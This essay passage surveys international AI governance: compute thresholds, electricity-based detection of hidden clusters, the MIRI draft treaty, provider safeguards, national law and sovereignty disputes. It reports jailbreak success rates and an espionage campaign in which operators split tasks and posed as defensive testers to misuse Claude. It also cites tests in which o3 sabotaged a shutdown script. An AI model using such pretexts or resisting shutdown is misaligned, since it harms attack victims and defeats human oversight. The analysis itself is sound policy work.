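A missed site matters more when the limit is lower. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, but would need over three years to reach 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten found that two of the four proposals with specific limits would ban training only above 10²⁷. Satellites would help a great deal in enforcing a ban at that level, but much less in enforcing MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

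Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026) points out in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even 16 H100s run day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. Utilities have already found hidden users of similar size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites. The utility cut the thefts by more than 80%, partly by comparing the electricity entering an area with the total on its customers' meters.

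The harder case is a cluster inside a larger business, whose ordinary power use masks it. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal 16 H100s. Suppose inspectors visit such sites at random, and let N be the number of possible sites, K the number that contain a hidden cluster and n the number of visits. The chance of missing every cluster is about (1 − n/N)^K. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors therefore need:

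n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

Parshall spreads the visits over two years. With about 130 hidden clusters, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year. With 13, enough for 10²⁵, they would need about 24,000. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The same formula gives about 91,000 visits a year if there are only two clusters. A large conspiracy is much easier to find than a small one, and MIRI's limit is low enough that a small one could break it.

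These figures depend on inspectors always recognising a cluster when they enter the building, and on honest electricity data. They leave out sites that generate their own power off the grid. A government looking for a rogue company could get honest electricity data, but a foreign inspector looking for that government's own secret project would have to trust records that the government could falsify.

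Electricity records can also expose private life. Parshall describes how Sacramento's public utility helped police look for cannabis growers by giving them lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about seven times as much, so a search for AI chips could ignore nearly all homes, but not if the limit fell to a few chips.

Better methods of training across separate sites make this monitoring harder. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a developer using many small sites could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit without registering any of them. Rahman recommends chip tracking, financial investigation, whistleblowing and a limit on each cluster's memory as well as its speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that large training runs will become physically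 undetectable within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that governing AI compute in general would require total control of distributed computing.

Mueller's objection resembles Hodak's, but Mueller underrates chip tracking. A chip that inspectors have followed from the factory remains on the register whether it is in a large building or a small one. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Mueller would be right if developers could train dangerous models on ordinary consumer devices, which nobody tracks.

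### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft shows what strict supervision would involve. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Its Director-General could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

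The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

| Training | Rule | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | New general models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring | A run of more than a week on 16 H100s |
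| Below 10²² | Allowed without oversight | Small experiments |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned | Major changes to a model that is already public |

For a training run in the middle range, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only approved methods. Training could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both agreed in writing. Scher and colleagues set the top limit below the level of leading models in 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it.

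The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, including to run existing models. Chip factories would also be supervised, and the draft includes separate measures against states that refuse to join.

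If a member suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Council must agree by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, though doing so would look suspicious. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto by giving both countries all the information that the Technical Body collects and letting each run its own investigations.

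### From companies to laboratories and individuals

At the scale that Baker and colleagues chose, supervision affects major AI developers, large cloud companies and a few governments. The MIRI draft reaches much further. An owner would have to declare three servers with eight H100s each as a cluster if they were in the same building, and a university department or a start-up could own that many. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s because so few individuals own that many, at a price of about $500,000 in 2025. They also expect governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which could put a private buyer on record.

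The research rules would apply to people who may own no chips. They would cover research on better ways to train general models, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would class each type of research as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research. They would punish banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

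To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The number of people affected would depend on whom the authorities consider relevant. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

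Interviews and employment checks belong to the sixth rung of the ladder of monitoring, which covers people's lives offline. They would affect thousands of people, not billions, and nobody would monitor most people's computing. This goes beyond supervising sites but is far from a global surveillance system.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on chips would otherwise stop working. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A developer could then match a training run of 10²⁴ operations using 10²². That would take 16 H100s about a week, or a single H100 about four months. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible, and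 call the attempt "certainly not morally desirable".

They therefore want to monitor a few thousand researchers now to avoid having to monitor everyone later. This makes sense only if the research ban works, and such a ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop an alternative kind of AI in secret. A single discovery can also greatly reduce the computing needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

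Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse central registers and the tracking of researchers. They consider the present course more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence may be near, but people who mainly fear criminal misuse of ordinary models have less reason to accept the research rules.

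### What the supervision of sites cannot reach

Supporters of this position don't claim it would work forever. Baker and colleagues think governments probably can't keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely, as chips and algorithms improve. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

Watching large data centres can cover both the training of leading models and their mass deployment, since serving millions of customers also takes thousands of chips. It does not cover small-scale use, which Baker and colleagues exclude from their framework, though they admit that a leading model might be dangerous even when few people run it. They suggest that chip features and network taps might help if developers encrypted a model's weights so that only monitored chips could run it, but this would not work for weights that are already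 public.

For a similar reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop training before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. They write that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. They also regard it as infeasible to stop people using already-released open-weight models, so their draft bans only large modifications to them. The hacker in Taiwan was short of computing power and could almost certainly have kept the same machines without declaring them, even if every country had joined the MIRI agreement.

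## The view that national law and AI companies can do the work

Before the hacker in Taiwan turned to local models, several commercial services had refused to help with the break-ins. They did so without a treaty or an inspector. Supporters of the third position want to extend this kind of control. The companies that run the most capable models would refuse dangerous requests, and each government would make sure that companies selling in its market did so. If enough large markets adopted similar rules, the limits would be global in effect, though each state policed only its own territory.

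Aviation already works roughly this way. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets safety standards, and each state licenses its own airlines and pilots. The US aviation authority also assesses other countries' regulators, and airlines from a country whose regulator falls short can't add new services to the United States.

Banking is a closer parallel, because banks watch their own customers. Banks must identify their customers, look for suspicious payments and report these to an agency in their own country. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group, reviews how well each country enforces the rules and publishes lists of those that do badly. Foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more caution, or turn them away.

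Results in banking are not encouraging. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money moving around the world, and probably about 0.2%. That figure leaves out the criminals whom the rules deter, and even weak controls make laundering harder because launderers have to succeed repeatedly. Such controls would help less against someone planning a catastrophic use of AI, who may need to succeed only once.

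### How a provider enforces a limit

Documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 describe broadly the same sequence of controls:

1. The provider checks who the customer is. OpenAI asks developers who want some of its most advanced models for a government-issued identity document, and one document can vouch for only one organisation every 90 days.
2. Software called a classifier examines requests and answers as they pass. For biology, OpenAI's safety report on ChatGPT agent describes two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations on the subject, and a slower model then judges whether the content is dangerous.
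3. The provider keeps logs. By default, OpenAI stores developers' requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic may keep conversations that break its rules for two years, and the classifier's scores for seven.
4. Staff review serious cases. At OpenAI, a small team reads conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm other people.
5. The provider closes the account.
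6. It may inform the authorities. OpenAI's reviewers can refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

This is content monitoring, but each company sees only its own customers' requests. Officials learn of a case only if the company reports it or a court orders disclosure.

Classifiers, logs, account bans and identity checks depend on one another. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested 10,000 machine-written "jailbreaks", or prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. About 86% worked on an unprotected model and 4.4% on one with classifiers. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, a user who made twenty would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts are logged, so the provider can close the account before one succeeds. The ban lasts only if the user can't open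 another account under a false name, so identity checks matter even to a company with good classifiers.

Some dangerous projects consist entirely of requests that look harmless on their own, so Anthropic uses software to summarise individual conversations and search the summaries for patterns across an account.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that used its model Claude. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tried to break into about thirty organisations around the world, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators split the attack into small technical tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic, an American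 company, interrupted an operation run from China without anyone asking the Chinese government for access. Over ten days, it traced the operation, closed accounts, warned victims and shared what it had learned with the authorities.

A few of the break-ins had succeeded by then. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the group had also got past the first control. This information comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. Closing the accounts did nothing to prevent the group from switching to a model that no provider monitors.

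US law already requires online providers that find child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, which passes most of the reports on to police abroad. For weapons and hacking, the two companies' documents largely let the company decide whether to report.

A government that relies on this system also needs to know that providers do what they say they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) says that people outside the leading developers have no dependable means of checking what those companies claim about safety and security. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation maintains that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year. It wants government to set the standards and penalise companies that miss them.

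American proposals differ over who should do the checking:

- OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would build a national framework on existing state laws and strengthen CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.
- The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.
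- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place independent examiners inside the companies, as happens at large banks and nuclear plants.

The industry has meanwhile made its own accord. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. That seems right, since a provider that refuses customers loses money to competitors that accept them.

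All these plans focus on a few large firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating such firms as organisations, instead of writing rules for each model or use. It warns that rules on use can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, and often much more so.

### Which controls exist, and against whom they work

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the most systematic survey of these tools, classifies twenty mechanisms for governing inference as monitoring, verification or enforcement. It rates the readiness of each on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using evidence from four commercial providers.

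Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms get the top rating, which means a major provider already uses the underlying technology in commercial production. This is a low bar, because a mechanism can qualify even if nobody has shown that it is reliable enough for a regulator or can withstand a determined opponent. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

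Ansari then asked how the mechanisms would fare against different opponents, sorted by skill and by role.

| Who is trying to evade the controls | Example of evasion | How the controls hold up |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | Spreading a project over many accounts | Fairly well against people of low or medium ability |
| A company or state that runs the model for others or for itself | Giving a false account of which model is running | Well only if the operator cooperates; none is adequate against a highly capable state |
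| Someone who retrains the model | Removing its tendency to refuse | Safeguards inside the model fail, but controls on the provider's platform can survive |
| The developer | Training below a legal threshold and making up the difference with more inference | Current thresholds do not cover inference |

Most of these mechanisms depend on the model's operator wanting to enforce the rule, or at least answering to somebody who does. A state that runs a model on its own machines controls the classifier, the logs and the reviewers. It could remove them all, or apply them to everybody except its own agencies.

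The ratings also cover only models that commercial providers host. Ansari treats models on private machines as a gap in coverage, and the hacker in Taiwan eventually used one of these.

Identity checks are harder for inference than for training. A company that rents out thousands of chips for a training run deals with a few large customers and has time to investigate them. A company selling inference handles a huge number of small requests, many written by other programs, and the customer on the account may be a business with thousands of users of its own. Ansari adds that checking individual requests affects privacy much more directly than checking training runs, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

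### How national law reaches abroad

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider. The maximum fine for a small company is €15 million, even when that exceeds 3% of its turnover.

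A foreign company could make a safer version for Europe alone, but selling one version everywhere is often cheaper. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the result the "Brussels Effect". In Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly say this effect extends the Act's influence beyond Europe. They also report that the Commission has begun to soften and delay parts of the Act.

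The EU AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, but most of its rules for large models apply to the developer. Developers have extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. As Ansari points out, that threshold does not count the computing later used to run the model. A model trained with a hundredth of the computing can sometimes match a larger one by using more computing on each answer.

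Enforcement also depends on companies reporting what goes wrong, because the European Commission can impose a heavy fine only if it finds out that something happened. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty over what the law requires.

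China is instead trying to control what leaves the country. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including certain models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft does not cover access from abroad through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

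The exemptions leave open the two easiest routes for a foreign criminal, who can use a Chinese model online or download a published one. A Chinese provider can still refuse an online request, as the hacker in Taiwan found, but the export rules don't require it to. The draft would give Beijing control over where Chinese companies install their best unpublished models. That control is more useful for industrial policy and state security than for stopping misuse.

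In June 2026, the United States showed how far a national order can reach when it invoked export controls to keep foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the country, Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to War on the Rocks, and followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards.

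The models were then unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Americans lost access too, probably because a provider that doesn't know its customers' nationality can't exclude only foreigners. Anthropic complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

This was a global limit that one state enforced on its own territory, without inspecting anything abroad. It worked because the models ran on machines that an American company controlled. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on the models lost the service and had no say in the decision. The episode gives other governments a reason to want their own models, and the US government can't switch those off.

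### Certifying countries instead of companies

When rules differ between countries, developers and customers have a reason to move to the most permissive country. To prevent this, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would set minimum standards and check whether each state had suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them, much as aviation auditors examine national authorities. It would not license companies or inspect their models.

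Certification would matter because it would affect a state's trade. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest making both rules a condition of certification, so that a state couldn't stay certified while trading freely with uncertified countries.

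The plan is much less intrusive than the MIRI treaty. International auditors would review laws, budgets and enforcement records, while each country's own officials would deal with the companies. A state could stay outside, though at a disadvantage.

That cost depends on who joins. If the United States, the EU and China were all members, few countries could afford to be excluded. If one of them stayed out, its trading partners would have to choose between the certificate and a major market. The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell from a car part whether an uncertified model was used to design it, so importers would have to document their suppliers' software, and some would lie.

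The same problem arises with coalitions of friendly states. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to coordinate their rules and restrict adversaries' access to chips. It objects, as Bostrom does about partial policing, that risks such as biological weapons can cross the coalition's borders.

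Martin and Kelly (2026) start from the rivalry between the United States and China, which makes universal membership so hard. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries.

Suppose each of two governments values both holding back at 3, racing while the other holds back at 2, both racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the chance that the other government will hold back, holding back is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore the better choice whenever p is above one half. But if a government valued racing while the other holds back at 4 instead of 2, it would do better to race whatever the other did.

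These values are invented, but they illustrate two conditions. Each government must believe that winning the race would be worse than a shared pause, for instance because the winner might lose control of its system. Each must also have good reason to expect the other side to comply, which the verification that Martin and Kelly consider possible could provide. Both countries' current behaviour suggests that at least one condition doesn't yet hold.

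Their Just Security essay from the summer compares AI development to laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The World Health Organization publishes safety standards for that work, and states apply them through their own laws and guidance, with stricter security for more dangerous organisms. No binding treaty sets these standards. Martin and Kelly would like developers to build the riskiest AI models under similar conditions.

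They regard national rules as a step towards a treaty, not a replacement for one. They write that Canada and other middle powers can't regulate laboratories that are neither registered nor based in their territory. The countries where those laboratories are would have to act, and Martin and Kelly criticize how the United States does so. They want governments to control AI through rules that are public, set in advance and open to review. In their comparison, the EU comes closest to this, while the United States relies on procurement and ad hoc orders that companies can contest only afterwards. To trust American enforcement, another state would have to trust whoever was president at the time.

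### When the government is the customer

National enforcement assumes that governments want to stop the dangerous use, so this view is weakest when the user is the government. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the plan by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI. In those areas, any limit has to come from a country's other laws or the provider's contract.

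In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the second of these. The US military began using Claude in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later events from a court opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused.

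On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) described this as the first such designation of an American company.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was over who decides. The government argues that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces do. This is a serious argument, since nobody elected Anthropic, and a company could use the same power to impose limits the public would reject.

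But a promise to keep to lawful uses rules out only what the law already forbids. The civil-liberties groups American Civil Liberties Union and Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) supported Anthropic in court and warned of what AI could do with the data that the department and other agencies already collect. Even Anthropic's clause would have given people abroad little reassurance, because its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans.

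The courts have divided. Anthropic faced two designations under separate statutes and challenged them in different courts, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her finding that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

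On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Because the designations rest on different laws, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the second despite losing the case over the first.

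Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree, because it had overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

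A victory for Anthropic would protect it from being blacklisted, but the Pentagon still wouldn't have to accept the company's limits. The department can buy from a supplier with looser terms or run an open-weight model itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) recommends that governments run open-weight models because no vendor can then withdraw the capability or change the terms of use. A government that follows this advice becomes the kind of operator that Ansari found no adequate way to control.

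## The view that no outside body should oversee a country's AI

A government that refuses limits from its own supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, is even less likely to accept them from foreign inspectors. Two groups with partly conflicting interests oppose outside oversight. American strategists believe that the United States is ahead in AI and that international rules would make it lose that lead. Governments with few AI chips suspect that the leading countries would write the rules and use them to stay ahead.

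### The strategic case against AI arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the American argument at length. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American security institute that published the article, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section on the current state of AI, which includes the argument about verification.

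Dodge and Hochberg start from the view that states race for technology because they have conflicting political aims. They think China wants to overturn the present international order, and that a treaty about AI would not change this. They then make four claims:

- China would cheat. Its leaders would take the benefits of an agreement and ignore its restrictions at home, as Dodge and Hochberg say they have done with trade agreements.
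- The United States would comply, because its legal system generally enforces treaties. The same text would therefore restrain an open society but not a closed one.
- Inspectors could not verify compliance. A single model might draft a contract, a phishing email and a protein design on the same day, without any change that an inspector could count.
- The United States would lose its advantage. China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if others slow down while it speeds up.

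Supporters of this view also object to sharing technology in return for restraint. Under President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" policy of 1953, countries received nuclear materials and training for peaceful purposes, and some used that help in weapons programmes.

The four claims depend on one another. If both countries kept an agreement to freeze training, the freeze would preserve the American lead. China would gain an advantage only by cheating, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the risk. Let G be what a cheat gains if nobody notices, L what it loses if somebody does, and q the chance of detection. On average, cheating pays when:

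(1 − q) × G > q × L, or equivalently q < G / (G + L)

If the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected, a 50% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. If the loss is only a tenth of the gain, the chance has to be about 91%. These numbers are invented, but Dodge and Hochberg would put the loss very low. They point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to punish it.

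Dodge and Hochberg's claim about verification is right for limits on use but much weaker for limits on training, since a large training run is easier to spot from outside. They assert that computing time can't be inspected or capped, but they don't discuss the methods that Baker and colleagues describe.

The objection that open societies are easier to inspect than closed ones is harder to answer. The verification methods that need no new technology rely on whistleblowers, interviews and foreign intelligence. An engineer who reported a violation in Shanghai would take a far greater risk than one in San Francisco, and would have no free press or independent court to turn to. Inspectors might therefore learn more about American violations than Chinese ones, even if both governments had signed the same terms.

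### Denial as the alternative to a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative to a treaty is for the United States to keep advanced AI from its adversaries. It would withhold chips, chipmaking technology, cloud access, software and expertise from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and press its allies to do the same. They cite estimates, from works dated 2022 to 2024, that Western control of these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, this means that between a quarter and a half of that control would remain after a decade.

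Their examples show how poorly governments enforce the existing controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services. To close those routes, the United States would have to know where the chips went and who was renting them. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would want much the same information, so if computing power couldn't be monitored or capped, denying other countries chips would fail too.

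Denying China American technology could slow Chinese laboratories, but they would continue their work unmonitored, and a pathogen released in China could still reach the United States. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They say such behaviour makes it very important to control the spread of advanced AI, but denial would not control what China built for itself.

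The United States could refuse to join a treaty until it was satisfied with the inspections, and it could leave if China cheated. Leaving would not recover the time it had lost by complying, so the objection has some merit. It supports demanding good verification and a quick way out, but it does not show that every possible agreement would be a disaster.

### What the American government rejects

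White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He said that governance must be local, and that centralising it in the name of safety would make tyrannical uses of AI more likely. He took the same position at the Security Council in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

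The administration also distrusts the other countries that would shape global rules. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), it complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that Chinese companies had tried to influence international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The concern is reasonable, because an international body could promote surveillance as well as restrain it.

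The United States opposes even outside bodies that have no power over anyone. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who review existing research and publish an annual report. When the General Assembly appointed them, the American delegate demanded a vote and objected "with sovereignty in mind", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

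The panel's research reports give no one the power to search premises or override national laws, so the panel poses no threat to sovereignty in Max Huber's sense. The United States worries about what might follow. It supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one the next time. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation said the text "risks starting down" a path to a global regime with centralised control.

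The position has softened a little in practice. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the administration was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyber threats, deepfakes and risks to infrastructure, but had not decided. At the Security Council in September, Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

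As of late 2026, the United States will exchange warnings with a rival but won't give an international body authority over American AI. President Trump has called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### China's official position

China also appeals to sovereignty, but it supports a role for the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty and obey local law when they supply AI abroad. It opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, as well as exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that stop other countries from developing AI. That last objection is roughly how Beijing sees American chip controls. In the initiative, China also supports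 talks within the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 again lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. When China's premier, Li Qiang, presented it, he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as an attempt to build a structure in which Beijing sets the rules. China was courting developing countries before then. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) notes that in July 2024 China secured a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that a further Chinese document in October 2026, the "Xiong'an Vision", called for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

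According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China isn't opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres. A government can support a UN institution assuming it will work by consensus and leave enforcement to each state. The two Chinese documents fit that kind of oversight much better than the MIRI draft, under which American officials would have to approve some Chinese training runs in writing.

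### Countries with few chips

For most governments, the chips counted under a treaty would be in other countries. In 2024 the researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins mapped where the largest cloud companies keep their AI processors. They placed countries with chips suitable for training in the "Compute North", those with chips better suited to inference in the "Compute South", and those with no public AI cloud in the "Compute Desert". A state can most easily regulate computers on its own territory, so countries in the South and the Desert have less to regulate and less to bargain with.

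They have also had little say in the rules so far. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly from the Global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives.

Several leaders raised this view at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was the bluntest, saying "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and deployment strategy. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted an African role in rule-making and connected this to the continent's minerals.

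Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI, but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A cap on training affects countries differently depending on when they started. Companies in the United States and China have already trained their large models and could keep selling access to them. A country that had planned to train its first large model next year would have to keep buying access instead.

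The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons shows how long that kind of inequality can last. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Those states promised to pursue disarmament but still have their weapons more than half a century later. India has always refused to sign, arguing that the treaty discriminates between countries.

Most of these governments don't share the American objection to international rules as such. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". At the Bridgetown summit in November, she said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She also said participants wanted support for an international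 effort to keep the most advanced models under human control. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was closer to the American position and promised not to regulate AI in advance.

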